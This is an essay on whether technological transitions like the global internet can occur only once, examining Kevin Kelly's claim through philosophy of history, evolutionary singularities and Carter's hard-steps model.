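# Whether major technological transitions can happen only once

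## The claim that a planet is wired together only once

A major technological transition is a change in technology that alters how a whole society lives and what it can do next. Farming and industry are examples, and global communication is the most recent candidate. Such changes differ in how often they have begun. People in separate regions developed some inventions independently, while other inventions seem to have started in one place and spread to everyone else. The difference matters for predicting the next transition and for judging whether people could repeat an old one after losing it.

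Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of the American technology magazine *Wired*, wrote in *We Are the Web* (2005) that the inhabitants of each planet first wire its parts into one large machine only once in the planet's history. The machine may run faster later, he added, but "there is only one time when it is born," and he told his readers that they were alive at that time. The claim comes near the end of a magazine article about the first ten years of the popular Web. Kelly meant it to make people marvel, and he gives no argument for it.

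### What Kelly counts as the Machine

Kelly uses "the Machine" to mean a single computer made up of the internet and its services, every chip and device attached to it "from scanners to satellites", and the billions of people who use it. Each personal computer is roughly equivalent to one transistor in this larger computer, and by his count there were about a billion personal computers in 2005. The network handled a million emails a second, so he said its email ran at one megahertz. He also compared it with a human brain, which had about a hundred times as many connections as the trillion or so links between the Web's fixed pages, though the Web was doubling every few years. These are comparisons of size, and a network could have as many links as a brain without doing anything a brain does.

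In this account, people are part of the Machine because they program it by using it. Someone who labels a photograph on the photo-sharing site Flickr helps teach the network which names go with which images. Kelly thought the hundred billion clicks that people made on web pages each day also helped teach it.

Kelly dates the Machine's birth to about August 1995, when Netscape, the maker of an early web browser, first sold its shares to the public. Cables and computers had linked researchers long before that. But the internet hardly existed for most people before the browser, and the National Science Foundation, the American agency that ran its main trunk lines, had kept commerce off it until 1991 and opened it fully to online trade only in May 1995. After the share sale, Kelly writes, it became clear that ordinary people could make things that anyone with a connection could see. His date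 therefore marks a change in who took part. He half concedes that the wiring is older when he writes that the Machine had been running without a break for at least ten years, or "30 if you want to be picky". In the same article, he describes the Machine as both newly born and still "fetal". Only about a billion people, one-sixth of the world's population, were online when he wrote.

Kelly's later writings changed the boundaries of the planetary computer again. *Dimensions of the One Machine* (2007), a post on his blog The Technium, described it as the next stage of technology, still to come. *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism* (2008) defined the boundary more strictly. The Machine includes any computing device while it is communicating with the internet, so a laptop drops out during a flight and rejoins when it reconnects on the ground. Kelly also proposed four stages of growth: a manufactured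 superorganism (a whole composed of parts that can also act by themselves), then an autonomous one, then a smart one, then a conscious one. His hunch was that the Machine had passed the first two stages and was entering the third.

Kelly was more cautious in a public lecture six years later, *Technium Unbound* (2014), where he put the existing system just above the first stage and likened it to a planet-sized mushroom. By then he was also describing something broader, the "technium", his word for the web of all technologies that depend on one another, which he guessed was perhaps two hundred years old. Depending on the description, the single birth happened around 1800, around 1975 or in 1995, or had not happened by 2007.

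### Transitions, networks and independent origins

Kelly's own list of major transitions is narrower than the definition given above. The Technium's *Major Transitions in Technology* leaves out iron, steam power and electricity because Kelly is counting changes in how people organize information. He names six: language, writing, printing, science, industrial production and universal communication. Writing, for example, let people examine how ideas were arranged, index them and retrieve them, which sped up trade and the making of calendars and laws. The anthropologists Bentley and O'Brien (2012) describe a similar series of tipping points, beginning with language, in *Cultural Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Storage and Transmission of Information*. Kelly's list omits farming, although few changes have done more to alter how whole societies live. The choice of list therefore affects which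 past cases anyone can compare with the Machine.

Kelly took the pattern from biology. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry had described eight major transitions in the history of life in which smaller units joined to form a larger one, such as the step from single cells to many-celled organisms. The Technium's *The Ninth Transition of Evolution* proposes a global superorganism of humans and their machines as the next in that series. Kelly calls universal communication "the greatest (but not final)" ordering of information. So the event he presents as unrepeatable in 2005 is also, in his view, part of a series that will continue.

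A planetary network is a system of links through which most inhabited parts of the Earth can exchange messages or goods. The internet is the obvious example. Unlike Kelly's Machine, a planetary network does not require computers or a merging of minds, so older systems such as telegraph cables and shipping lines can also qualify. Its links must reach most inhabited places, though, which Kelly's Machine does not require.

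An independent origin is one that was neither copied from nor caused by an earlier case of the same kind. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at the theory of evolution by natural selection without taking it from the other. Kelly (2010) argues in *What Technology Wants* that if both men had died early, someone else would have reached the theory with different arguments and evidence. However, Darwin and Wallace had both read Thomas Malthus on population, so their work had a shared influence even though neither relied on the other.

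The Web's history offers a looser example. Vannevar Bush, an American engineer, outlined the idea of linked pages in 1945, and Ted Nelson began to design a system of them in 1965. According to Kelly, few of the programmers who built the Web in the 1990s knew of Nelson's work. His ideas may still have influenced them, because an idea can reach people who have never heard of its author.

In his 2014 lecture, Kelly even called independent invention "the norm". He reasoned that a new idea is usually a small last addition to a large stock of existing ones, and many people have access to the same stock. This is in tension with the 2005 claim. If the parts of the Machine are things that people invent repeatedly, the whole must be unique for some other reason, perhaps its size or the fact that it takes up the entire planet.

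### The technological singularity

The best-known claim about an unrepeatable moment in technology is the technological singularity, a supposed future point at which machine intelligence improves itself so fast that people before it cannot foresee what follows. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, first raised the idea in print in 1983 and developed it in a paper for a NASA symposium, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge (1993) defines the event by its cause, the creation of intelligence greater than human. He argues that such minds will speed up progress and can create still more intelligent minds, each in less time than the last. Vinge compares the change with the rise of humankind. Animals adapt at about the speed of natural selection, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He expected machines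 to bring another jump of that size, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

The only example is hypothetical, and Vinge takes it from the statistician I. J. Good. In the 1960s Good described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people ever needed to make, provided that it remained under control.

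Unlike Vinge's singularity, which has a definite trigger, the one described by the inventor Ray Kurzweil depends partly on the observer. *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006) defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so quickly and widely that it irreversibly alters human existence on the planet. Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines along the way. His book *The Singularity Is Near* adds that growth rates would remain finite throughout, though the change would look like a rupture in history, at least to people who had not enhanced themselves.

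Vinge's account of the singularity overlaps with the Machine at one point, since one of his four possible routes to superhuman intelligence is a large computer network that "wakes up" together with its users. Kelly also thought advanced machine intelligence was more likely to arise in the global network than in a stand-alone computer. But he rejected Kurzweil's forecast in a 2006 essay and again in the 2014 lecture. He does accept the weaker idea that people cannot picture beforehand what a new level of organization will be like.

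### Three questions in one sentence

In his sentence about the wiring of planets, Kelly makes claims about the past, what could still happen on Earth, and every inhabited planet, and each claim needs its own evidence.

Historians can judge whether Earth has been wired together only once so far, but someone must first define what counts as wiring a planet. If having a sixth of humanity online is enough, Earth had met that standard by 2005. A stricter standard gives a later date, and one that doesn't require computers may give a much earlier date or include more than one case.

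A planet-wide network might arise again on Earth in two ways. People could lose the present network and build another, or a second could grow up separately beside the first. A rebuilt network would not necessarily be an independent origin, since builders who worked from surviving manuals and machines would be recovering what their ancestors had made. Rebuilding would also be difficult. In the 2014 lecture, Kelly described Thomas Thwaites's attempt to make an electric toaster from raw materials. Thwaites smelted copper in his backyard and cast a plastic case. The toaster cost about two thousand dollars, compared with thirty for one from a shop, and ran for thirty seconds. Kelly concluded that every complex tool depends on hundreds of others, which makes a network of billions of such tools hard to start from nothing. But Thwaites worked alone, and a whole society with generations to spare is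 in a different position.

Kelly wrote of "each planet", but Earth is the only planet that anyone has seen wired together. In his lecture, he imagined himself as a visitor from elsewhere cataloguing all the civilizations in the galaxy. He mentioned existing schemes such as the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by whether they control the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. We can so far put only one real entry in such a catalogue. To defend the claim that any planet must be wired together only once, someone would have to name a process by which a first network rules out a second, and then show that it would work for inhabitants quite unlike humans.

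A yes to this last question would also settle the other two, but a yes to both of those would not settle this one. Earth's inhabitants may have built only one planetary network because they have had little time to build more, or for some reason specific to Earth. However, a single earlier network that met the standard would refute the claim about every planet.

### What depends on the answers

If a planet is wired together only once, nobody can learn from earlier cases. Vinge had the same difficulty with the singularity. When he asked what would happen a month or two afterwards, he had "only analogies to point to". Early forecasts about the Web show how badly people can predict without earlier cases. Kelly recalls that *Time* magazine explained in late 1994 why the internet would never go mainstream, and that *Wired*, under his own editorship, expected something like television with 5,000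 channels. His own predictions were also uneven. In 2005 he expected that by 2015 the Machine would have an immune system able to eliminate viruses as soon as they were launched, but in November 2014 he was still recommending an immune system for the internet as an idea worth trying. These mistakes don't prove that the Web was unprecedented, since people also misjudge ordinary products.

There may also be no second attempt. By 2014 Kelly believed that people could not survive if the machine stopped working, and he warned that they had no backup from which to "reboot" it. When his host asked later in the same event about missiles that select their own targets, Kelly replied that when machines make decisions people dislike, people will correct them and try again, as parents do with children. That method suits parts of a system, where one failure leaves the rest standing, but it helps much less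 with the whole system if a society gets only one and depends on it to survive.

Vinge thought that nobody could prevent the singularity but that people could still choose its starting conditions, much as a small push sets off an avalanche. He admitted that the right push might not be clear. Such a choice matters far more if it comes only once. If the wiring of the planet is one of a series of transitions, as in Kelly's own list, the histories of writing, printing and industry offer at least some guidance, though the match is imperfect.

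## What it means to say that an event can happen only once

People use the phrase "only once" to make several different claims about an event, and some of these claims hold for every event there has ever been. To separate them, we need the difference between a kind and an instance. A kind is a general description, such as "a war", and an instance is one dated event that fits it, such as the war of 1914. Someone who says that a planet is wired together only once may mean any of these things:

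- No other event is the same dated event as this wiring.
- Only one wiring of the planet can be the first.
- The planet's inhabitants have wired it together once so far.
- The planet's inhabitants could never wire it together a second time.

### Truisms and real claims

Every event is unique if its time and place are counted as part of it. In that sense, a breakfast in Lisbon on a given morning is as unique as the wiring of the Earth, or any email that has crossed the network since. The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson (1963), in *Historical Science*, accepted that every object and event is unique if described in full, but added that some things are "more unique than others". A complex thing has more ways to differ from others of its class, so beds of sandstone can differ in more ways than pendulums can, and animals in more ways still. A planetary network may seem very unusual because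 it is complex, but its complexity only makes an exact copy unlikely, as it does for any animal.

Being first is also a trivial way for an event to be unrepeatable. Any kind of event that has happened has a first instance, barring ties, and no later instance can take its place. Simpson contrasts a chemical reaction with the chemist Lavoisier's first performance of an experiment that used it. The reaction occurs whenever the conditions are right, but the first performance could not recur, and it affected what Lavoisier and his successors did afterwards.

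Kelly's sentence about the planets is close to this truism. He wrote of the time when inhabitants "first" wire a planet, so the sentence would be true even if they rebuilt their network every thousand years. Calling the event a birth doesn't make the claim stronger, because anything that has a birth has only one, and billions of people have each had one.

Even if people have built a worldwide communications network exactly once so far, that is weak evidence that it can happen only once. By the usual count, there had been only one world war as of 1930, and the second began nine years later.

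Of the four claims, only the claim that a second wiring could never happen would make the event unrepeatable in an interesting sense. None of the others implies it. An event can be unique in having happened on a particular date even if very similar events follow, and the first event of its kind can have many successors.

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, distinguished two sorts of general statement. As *Popper on Strict and Numerical Universality* (2015) explains, a strictly universal statement has the form of a law, and a numerically universal statement is really a singular one. Popper's example of the second sort was a statement about the height of all the people now living on Earth, which a long list of statements about individuals could replace. "Nobody on Earth has yet built a second planetary network" is also numerically universal, because a person with complete records could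 check it, whereas "No planet's inhabitants can build a second" is strictly universal, because it covers planets and ages that nobody will ever be able to list.

Whether a kind of event can happen only once also depends on how narrowly the kind is described. A second "linking of a planet by computers running the software of 1995" is very unlikely, but only because the description includes so much of the first. "A large increase in how far people can send messages" has happened many times. Anyone trying to show that a second instance is impossible therefore has to fix the description before counting instances.

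A definition can rule out a second network in a more limited way. Kelly describes the Machine as one that "subsumes all other machines so that in effect there is only one Machine". If a network includes everything connected to it, two networks become one as soon as somebody links them. This definition rules out two linked networks at the same time, but it leaves open whether one network could fail and people could later build another.

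### Whether historians can generalize about unique events

The British historian H. A. L. Fisher thought that uniqueness severely limited what anyone could learn from history. In the preface to *A History of Europe* (1935), he wrote that wiser people had found a plot or a rhythm in the past, but that he could see only one emergency following another. He regarded history as a single great fact that allowed no generalizations because it was unique. Reviewing the book in *The Spectator*, the ancient historian J. L. Myres (1935) quoted Fisher's remark that "progress is not a law of nature." Fisher accepted that there had been progress but denied that anything guaranteed more of it.

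The historian E. H. Carr took the other side in *What Is History?* (1961). He argued that historians generalize as soon as they use ordinary words, since to call two conflicts "wars" is to treat them as alike. Talha, in *Notes from E. H. Carr’s What is History?*, quotes his best-known formula, that the historian is interested in "what is general in the unique". *History and Causality. Notorious E. H. Carr* gives one of his examples. Because the evidence does not settle whether Richard III murdered the two princes in the Tower of London, a historian will ask whether rulers of the time habitually killed their rivals, and the answer will rightly affect the verdict. Carr did not think such generalizations added up to a vast scheme into which every event must fit.

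Fisher and Carr were partly talking about different things. Fisher's unique fact is the whole of human history, and there is no other to compare it with. Carr's examples are events within history, such as wars and murders, and there are many of those. The wiring of the planet is a hard case because it resembles both. It is an event within history, so Carr's method should apply to it, but it involves most of humanity at once, and few other events are that large.

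In *Laws and Explanation in History*, the philosopher William Dray separated two senses of "unique". An event is absolutely unique if nothing else is exactly like it, which is true of every event. It is relatively unique if it differs from others of its class in ways that matter to the person studying it. Dray was replying to the philosopher Patrick Gardiner, who had pointed out that the Norman Conquest was unique in its date and place but that countries had invaded one another many times. Dray agreed but thought Gardiner had missed what historians usually want to know. An astronomer may explain an eclipse simply as one eclipse among many, whereas a historian of the French Revolution wants to know why it took a different course from the English or Russian one.

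Relative uniqueness depends on the aims of the inquiry. Cormier (1969), in *History, The Sciences, and Uniqueness*, describes this as one of two main ways to distinguish history from the sciences. The other is to say that historians study a different sort of object by different methods. Someone asking why the internet grew as it did will care about everything that sets it apart from earlier systems, but will care more about what the systems share when asking whether people could build another planetary network.

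In *The Problem of Uniqueness in History* (1961), Carey Joynt and Nicholas Rescher tried to say exactly where uniqueness lies in history. They granted that every event is unique as an individual. Events become comparable when people classify them, and explaining an event requires classifying it, because an explanation traces causes and causes involve generalizations. Historians take many of these generalizations from other fields. For example, a historian who says that a besieged town starved relies on facts about nutrition that hold in any century.

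But Joynt and Rescher held that historians also produce generalizations of their own, which apply only to a limited period. For thousands of years, for example, a long message usually travelled no faster than the person or ship carrying it. This pattern covered countless journeys, and it ended with the electric telegraph. Joynt and Rescher located the uniqueness particular to history in the limited duration of such patterns, not in a bare list of dated facts.

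In this sense, the wiring of the planet is unique if it ended some long-lasting patterns and started others. Kelly's article describes a possible example. Media companies had assumed that audiences would consume what professionals made, so home connections carried far more data in than out. Then millions of people began to publish. But even if this ended one period and began another, an old pattern could return. If the network failed for good, long messages might again travel at the speed of a ship, and people could later end that pattern a second time.

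### Kelly's own comparisons

Kelly's essay is a good test of these distinctions. Right after saying that the Machine is born only once, he writes that every few centuries "the steady march of change meets a discontinuity" and gives three earlier examples. The first is the axial age, when Confucius, Zoroaster and the Buddha founded lasting traditions. The others are the invention of modern science in the seventeenth century and the gathering of remarkable people around the American Revolution. He expects people three thousand years from now to see the years around 2000 as another such era.

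The Machine's birth can, without contradiction, be the only instance of "wiring a planet" and the fourth instance of "a pivotal era". But if it is the fourth, Kelly has to accept that the past can help us understand it, and he does. He draws two generalizations from his series, both clear examples of what Carr meant. People who live through such times usually fail to marvel at them, and first moments are often unimpressive. For example, he calls the Netscape share sale "a puny rocket" for so large an event.

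Kelly's examples are also a weak basis for generalizing. He chose them because they looked pivotal afterwards, so they cannot show how often an unimpressive event leads to nothing. His timing is also loose. Scholars usually date the axial age to between 800 and 200 BC, which leaves a gap of about eighteen centuries before modern science. The next two gaps, to 1776 and to 1995, are a century or two each.

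The axial age is also a poor model for an event that excludes others of its kind. Christianity and Islam, the two religions with the most followers today, both began after it, although Kelly remarks that few world religions did. Several traditions also arose during the axial age, in China, India and Persia. If the Machine's birth resembles the axial age, we should expect more than one such birth.

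### Popper's argument about a single process

Fisher asserted that a unique whole permits no generalizations, and Popper supplied an argument for a similar conclusion in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He used "historicism" to mean the belief that history follows laws or trends that lead inevitably to certain outcomes. Other writers use the word in almost the opposite way. *Historical Laws*, a 1959 review of the book, complains that it normally refers to schools of thought that stress the uniqueness of each culture. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints the main passages, and the argument in them goes like this:

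1. The evolution of life on Earth, or of human society, is a unique historical process.
2. Its steps obey causal laws, such as those of chemistry and heredity, but a description of its whole course is a single historical statement.
3. A law says that something happens in the same way in every case of a kind.
4. One case may suggest a law, and the suggestion may even be true, but scientists must test it on new cases before they take it seriously.
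5. People who can observe only one process have no new cases.

Popper concluded that nobody can test a law about the development of human society as a whole. He added that watching a unique process does not help us foresee its future, just as "the most careful observation of one developing caterpillar" will not help us predict that it will turn into a butterfly.

An observer of a single process can find a trend. Trends are real, but they last only as long as the conditions that support them. Popper took an example from Marx, who had observed that societies accumulate machinery and other means of production. Popper replied that we should hardly expect this to continue in a fast-shrinking population, and that a population might shrink for non-economic reasons. He thought the central mistake of historicism was to treat trends as unconditional. His remedy was to keep trying to imagine circumstances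 in which the trend would disappear.

The same reasoning applies to a planetary network. Suppose that people have built one and that no separate second one has followed, perhaps because the first still works and anyone who wants a connection can join it. The absence of a second network would then be a trend in Popper's sense, and it might end if the first broke down or split into parts whose operators refused to connect them.

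Popper's caterpillar example supports his case less than it seems to. Biologists can predict the butterfly because they have seen many caterpillars. The observer in the example cannot because he has seen only one, but there may still be a law that he does not know. People on Earth are in the observer's position because they know of only one inhabited planet. There may be a law about how inhabitants wire their planet together, and thousands of planets may obey it, but no one here has a way to find out.

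The argument shows that Earth's history alone cannot establish Kelly's claim about every planet, but does not refute it. The same objection applies to the idea that a civilization that lost its network would be bound to build another, since that is also a law of development with no second case to test it on.

### Repeated parts of a unique whole

We may be able to observe only one instance of a whole but many instances of its parts. Popper's own account of explanation allows for this. If somebody hangs a two-pound weight on a thread that can carry only one pound, the thread breaks. That particular break happens only once, but we can explain it because we know how such threads behave.

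The philosopher Carl Hempel gave a fuller example, which Dray discusses. A car stands in the street all night with its iron radiator full of water and the lid screwed on tightly. The temperature falls from 39°F to 25°F, and by morning the radiator has cracked. Laws about when water freezes and how its pressure changes as it freezes, together with the strength of the metal, explain the crack. Someone who knew these things could have predicted it the evening before. The explanation does not require a law about cracking radiators, or even an earlier case of a radiator cracking.

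A planetary network also has many repeated parts. Companies have laid hundreds of undersea cables, one country after another has gone online, and engineers have seen many failures and repairs. People can study how the cost of a link affects whether anyone builds it, or how a service grows once a person's friends have joined. With enough such knowledge, someone could estimate whether a second network would arise under stated conditions without having seen one. This is consistent with Popper's argument, because the laws come from many cases and the prediction depends on stated conditions. George Novack, in *Understanding History*, objected more broadly, from a Marxist position, that institutions and customs recur from day to day, so social life has regularities that people can study.

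Dray doubted that splitting up an event would solve the problem. A historian can divide the French Revolution into the meeting of the States General, the Tennis Court Oath, the trial of the king and so on. But each of these is also an unusual event whose peculiarities the historian will want to explain, so the same problem may arise for every part.

Dray's objection has little force for a cable, since what matters about a cable is much the same wherever it lies. It has more force for the National Science Foundation's decision to let businesses use the internet, because the officials had their own reasons. Fales (1980) draws a similar line in *Uniqueness and Historical Laws*. He argues that some objections to explanation by general laws fail where the explanation can be reduced to fundamental laws. But he thinks there are grounds for denying that explanations in terms of people's reasons can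 be reduced this way, so he holds that historical events are unique in more than a trivial sense.

People can compare events even when no general laws explain them. Williams, Williams and Williams (1998) argue in *Sociology and Historical Explanation* that historians and sociologists base their generalizations on analogies and use them to make sense of particular events. An agency's decision to open its network to business may resemble a government's decision to open a port to foreign ships. The resemblance can suggest what to look for, but it cannot prove what would happen next time.

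Simpson went further than Dray and rejected historical laws altogether. He argued that laws hold when other things are equal, which they never are in history. He mentioned a supposed law that mammals adapting to colder climates develop shorter feet. In one study, 36 percent of the mammals were exceptions to it. He also claimed that the circumstances that led to the Grand Canyon, or to the human species, were so intricate that they "simply cannot recur".

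A kind of event may happen again even if the circumstances that first caused it cannot return. Rivers have cut many canyons, each from different circumstances, although the Grand Canyon cannot recur in all its detail. So the fact that the world of the 1990s is gone does not show that nobody could build a planetary network again. That would require showing that no other starting point leads to such a network, or that people could never again reach a starting point that does.

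Human events also differ from canyons because people remember them. Dray cites Carr's 1951 remark that in history we should presume the same thing will not happen again, because people know what happened before and deliberately avoid repeating it. This could explain why a kind of event happens only once without relying on intricate circumstances. However, people also copy what they admire, so knowledge of a first network could make a second more likely.

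### Knowing a birth when it happens

Even if the network's birth was a single event, the people who were there may have had no way to know that it was one. The American philosopher Arthur Danto explained why in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), using what he called narrative sentences, which describe one event by referring to a later one. For example, "The Thirty Years' War began in 1618" describes something that happened in 1618, but it is true only because the fighting went on until 1648.

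Danto imagined an ideal chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens, including what people are thinking, and immediately writes it down. The chronicler's record for 1618 would include everything that happened that year, but it could not contain the sentence about the Thirty Years' War, because that sentence depends on later events. Someone in 1618 might have guessed that the war would last thirty years but could not have observed it.

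Kelly's article gives an example of how later events change the description of earlier ones. In 1989 he went to the American television company ABC to explain the internet. A senior vice-president told him that it would be "the CB radio of the '90s", after the two-way radios that had gone in and out of fashion. Kelly advised the executives to register the address abc.com, which nobody had taken, but a week later they still had not. The chronicler could have recorded all of this in 1989, but nobody could have called it the meeting at which ABC turned down the Web until the Web had succeeded.

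"Birth" works in the same way. In August 1995 a witness could report that Netscape's shares peaked at $75 on their first day of trading. Calling that day the birth of the Machine means that something large and lasting grew from it. By 2005 Kelly could look back on ten years of growth, but much of what he meant by the Machine, such as a new kind of mind, was still to come. His sentence was therefore partly a forecast, though he phrased it as a report. This may be why he described his own time as imaginary historians three thousand years in the future would see it.

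Calling an event the "first" of its kind may mean only that nothing similar came before it, which a contemporary with good records could know. It may also mean that the event began a series, which depends on what follows. Saying that an event happens "only" once is a stronger claim than either, because it covers all later time. Nobody could confirm it by observation while the planet still had inhabitants who might try again.

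Kelly complains that people alive at such times, including his contemporaries, should marvel but usually don't, as though they were not paying attention. On Danto's account, however, the events that would make their time remarkable had not yet happened. Many people have also marvelled at inventions that came to nothing, but later writers seldom count these cases.

### Whether the network has an origin

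The philosopher Christophe Malaterre (2025) offers a way to make the choice of a birth date less arbitrary, even if later events decide what counts as a birth. He argues that we ask about the origin of something only if it was absent before a certain time and then grew into a distinct and expanding web of causes and effects. The French Resistance qualifies because it spread from scattered acts into a movement with many members and activities, but a single decision, such as Descartes's choice in 1633 not to publish a book, does not.

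On this account, explaining an origin means finding a bottleneck, a narrow region where many lines of causes converge and from which the new thing spreads. For life, those lines might be the formation of tiny membranes, of molecules that copy themselves, and of other molecules that hold the two together. They would meet in the first simple cells, and everything alive would descend from those. Later developments must have depended on passing through the bottleneck, but it need not be a single moment or the most famous cause. How much detail to include depends on what the investigator wants to know.

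The network easily meets the two conditions for having an origin. Nothing like it existed in 1900, and it grew enormously in the ten years after the share sale. The bottleneck is harder to locate, and Kelly's date is a doubtful choice. If Netscape had waited a year to sell its shares, the cables and software would still have been there, and some other company could have attracted the investors. Malaterre makes a similar point about Charles de Gaulle's radio appeal of 18 June 1940, which was one of many triggers of the Resistance and cannot by itself account for it.

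The National Science Foundation's control of the main trunk lines is a better candidate. Kelly helped to run the WELL, an early online service whose paying customers could at first send email only to each other, because the agency's rules prevented it from linking to the internet. The WELL found a way round the rules in 1987, so the agency's control was already incomplete before it relaxed them. Private companies might also have built their own trunk lines. A historian would have to work out how much of the later growth depended on the agency's decision. Network scientists use a measure called betweenness centrality for this sort of question, based on how many of the paths through a network pass through a given point. Using it here would first require a map of the causes, which historians could disagree about.

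If the network does pass the test, with a bottleneck somewhere between the mid-1980s and 1995, it would have an origin in a fairly strict sense, but people could still build another. Malaterre distinguishes the origin of one particular thing from the origin of a type of thing, which investigators explain by comparing several cases. His main example is diseases that pass from animals to people. In each rabies outbreak, the virus has to get from an infected animal into a human body, a bottleneck that most viruses never get through. Outbreaks keep happening because one crossing doesn't prevent another.

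## Why a transition may have happened only once: chance, pre-emption or lost evidence

Many innovations in the history of life, such as bird feathers, seem to have arisen just once. Biologists call such an innovation an evolutionary singularity, a term unrelated to the technological singularity. Eyes that form images, by contrast, evolved perhaps forty times in separate lineages.

Biologists have examined the inference from "it happened once" to "it was improbable" more closely than historians of technology have, and some now reject it. By this inference, feathers are harder to evolve than eyes because they evolved only once, while eyes evolved many times. Likewise, if people have connected the world by wire only once, they were lucky to do it at all and would probably not manage it again.

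### De Duve's seven explanations

The biochemist Christian de Duve (2005), in *General Introduction*, the opening chapter of his book *Singularities*, distinguished seven kinds of explanation and ranked them from most to least probable:

- Deterministic necessity: physics and chemistry allowed only one result.
- Selective bottleneck: several versions existed, and competition left only one.
- Restrictive bottleneck: internal limits, such as an existing body plan, narrowed evolution to a single path.
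- Pseudo-bottleneck: several lineages existed, and all but one happened to die out.
- Frozen accident: chance picked one of several equally good options, and nothing could later reverse the choice.
- Fantastic stroke of luck: the event was so improbable that it could happen only once.
- Intelligent design, which he included only to dispute its standing as science.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same event. Several explain why a single version survives, however many times the transition started. De Duve was mainly interested in the machinery that all cells share, such as the parts that build proteins, and he put pure luck near the bottom of his list. Wilbrecht (2006), in *Cosmic Chemistry and the Origin of Life*, reports a lecture in which de Duve argued that "chance can be converted to necessity" when selection has enough possibilities to work on. For example, a one-in-a-million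 mutation is almost certain to turn up among billions of bacteria.

The main possible reasons a technological transition appears to have happened only once are that it was improbable, that other cases left no trace, or that the first case prevented others.

### Improbability and Carter's hard steps

The physicist Brandon Carter published the best-known argument for improbability in 1983. He drew it from the date at which humans appeared. As Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, explain, his reasoning went roughly like this:

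1. Humans appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old. The Sun's stable lifetime is about 10 billion years, so the two figures agree to within a factor of two.
2. The processes that drive evolution have nothing to do with those that make stars age. It would be a coincidence if the time that evolution typically needs to produce intelligent observers were close to the lifetime of a star. It is probably much shorter or much longer.
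3. If it were much shorter, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth.
4. If it is much longer, most planets never produce observers. On the few that do, observers must appear before the star fails, and they will probably appear after a large part of the available time has passed.
5. We did appear late, so the typical time is probably much longer than the life of a star, and observers like us are rare.

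The fourth step relies on a selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes produce observers. Observers exist only on planets where they evolved in time, so they will always find that evolution succeeded on their own planet, however rare such planets are.

Carter explained the improbability by supposing that human evolution required one or more hard steps, meaning steps that are unlikely to occur in the time a planet stays habitable. If a step takes 100 billion years on average, the chance that it happens within 5 billion years is about 5 percent, and within 10 billion nearly twice that, so the probability grows roughly in proportion to the time t. If two such steps must happen in order, doubling the time makes success about four times as likely. With n hard steps, the probability of completing them all grows as tⁿ.

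This formula also predicts when observers should appear. If T is the whole habitable period, the share of planets completing all n steps that have finished by time t is (t/T)ⁿ. The share of these planets that finish in the first half of the period is 50 percent with one hard step, 25 percent with two, about 3 percent with five, and about 0.1 percent with ten. On average, they finish n/(n + 1) of the way through the period. Carter thought humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's life, so he allowed only one or two hard steps.

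Later climate models changed the estimate by suggesting that life, or at least land plants, will die out between 1 and 1.9 billion years from now, long before the Sun leaves its stable phase. Humans would then have appeared 70 to 80 percent of the way through the habitable period, close to the average expected with three or four hard steps. Other researchers have since proposed lists of four to ten steps, and Carter had raised his number to six by 2008.

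The timing of the steps cannot show which ones were hard. In 1986 the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler proposed three tests for identifying them: a hard step must have happened only once, must be necessary for an intelligent species, and must involve many genes. The first test relies on the inference that a step that happened only once was improbable. Barrow and Tipler knew that a trait can also look unique because every other lineage that had it died out. They added the test about genes because a trait that depends on many genes is unlikely to vanish from a lineage without leaving traces in its descendants, but this doesn't help if the lineage left no descendants.

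The economist Robin Hanson and the Earth scientist Andrew Watson suggested also checking whether the steps are spread fairly evenly through time, as hard steps should be. On Carter's model, the dates of the completed steps are distributed randomly over the available period, however much the steps differ in difficulty. Mills and colleagues find that the gaps between the five leading candidates average 840 million years and that the longest is only two or three times the shortest, which they accept makes the model more plausible. The support is modest, though, because random dates are usually less evenly spaced than the candidates are. With five random dates, the standard deviation of the gaps is nearly as large as the average gap, whereas for the five candidates it is between a quarter and a half of the average.

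### An Earth that was not ready

The five candidates are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, the eukaryotic cell (the complex cell of animals, plants and fungi), multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Mills and colleagues propose that none of them was a hard step. Carter had ruled out quick evolution because he could think of no reason for humans to have been delayed. Mills and colleagues reply that the Earth's surface was unfit for humans, and for several of their ancestors, for most of the planet's history.

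Their main evidence is oxygen. The air held almost none until about 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and the level settled near its present value only about 400 million years ago. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, so humans could not have lived on Earth for the first 91 percent of its history. Open fires need about 88 percent of today's level, so an industry that burns fuel needs more oxygen than people do. Eukaryotic cells need far less, at most 0.4 percent, but even that was probably missing for the first half of Earth's history. Researchers still dispute how much the first animals needed.

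Life and photosynthesis arose without oxygen, so other conditions must have determined when they appeared. Life could not begin until oceans had formed and perhaps until the largest meteorite impacts had stopped. Cyanobacteria, the microbes that first released oxygen, cannot grow above about 73°C. Some chemical evidence suggests that the early seas were hotter than 70°C, in which case photosynthesis could not begin until they cooled. Many climate modellers think the seas were much milder. If so, the timing of photosynthesis needs a different explanation, such as the slow growth of dry land.

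On this account, each innovation has an environmental window, a period in which conditions allow it to arise and persist, and humans appeared late because their window opened late. A window explains why an innovation did not happen earlier, but it does not cause it.

If the rise of oxygen was itself a lucky accident, the hard steps would be geological instead of biological. Mills and colleagues answer that once cyanobacteria were producing oxygen, its build-up in the air may have been only a matter of time, though estimates of that time run from about 100,000 years to hundreds of millions. Part of Carter's coincidence still needs explaining, because the air took more than 4 billion years to become breathable on a planet that will be habitable for about 5.6 billion. Mills and colleagues suggest that the Earth may have been slow and that other planets may go through the same changes faster,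 but nobody can check this yet. They offer their account as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have refuted it.

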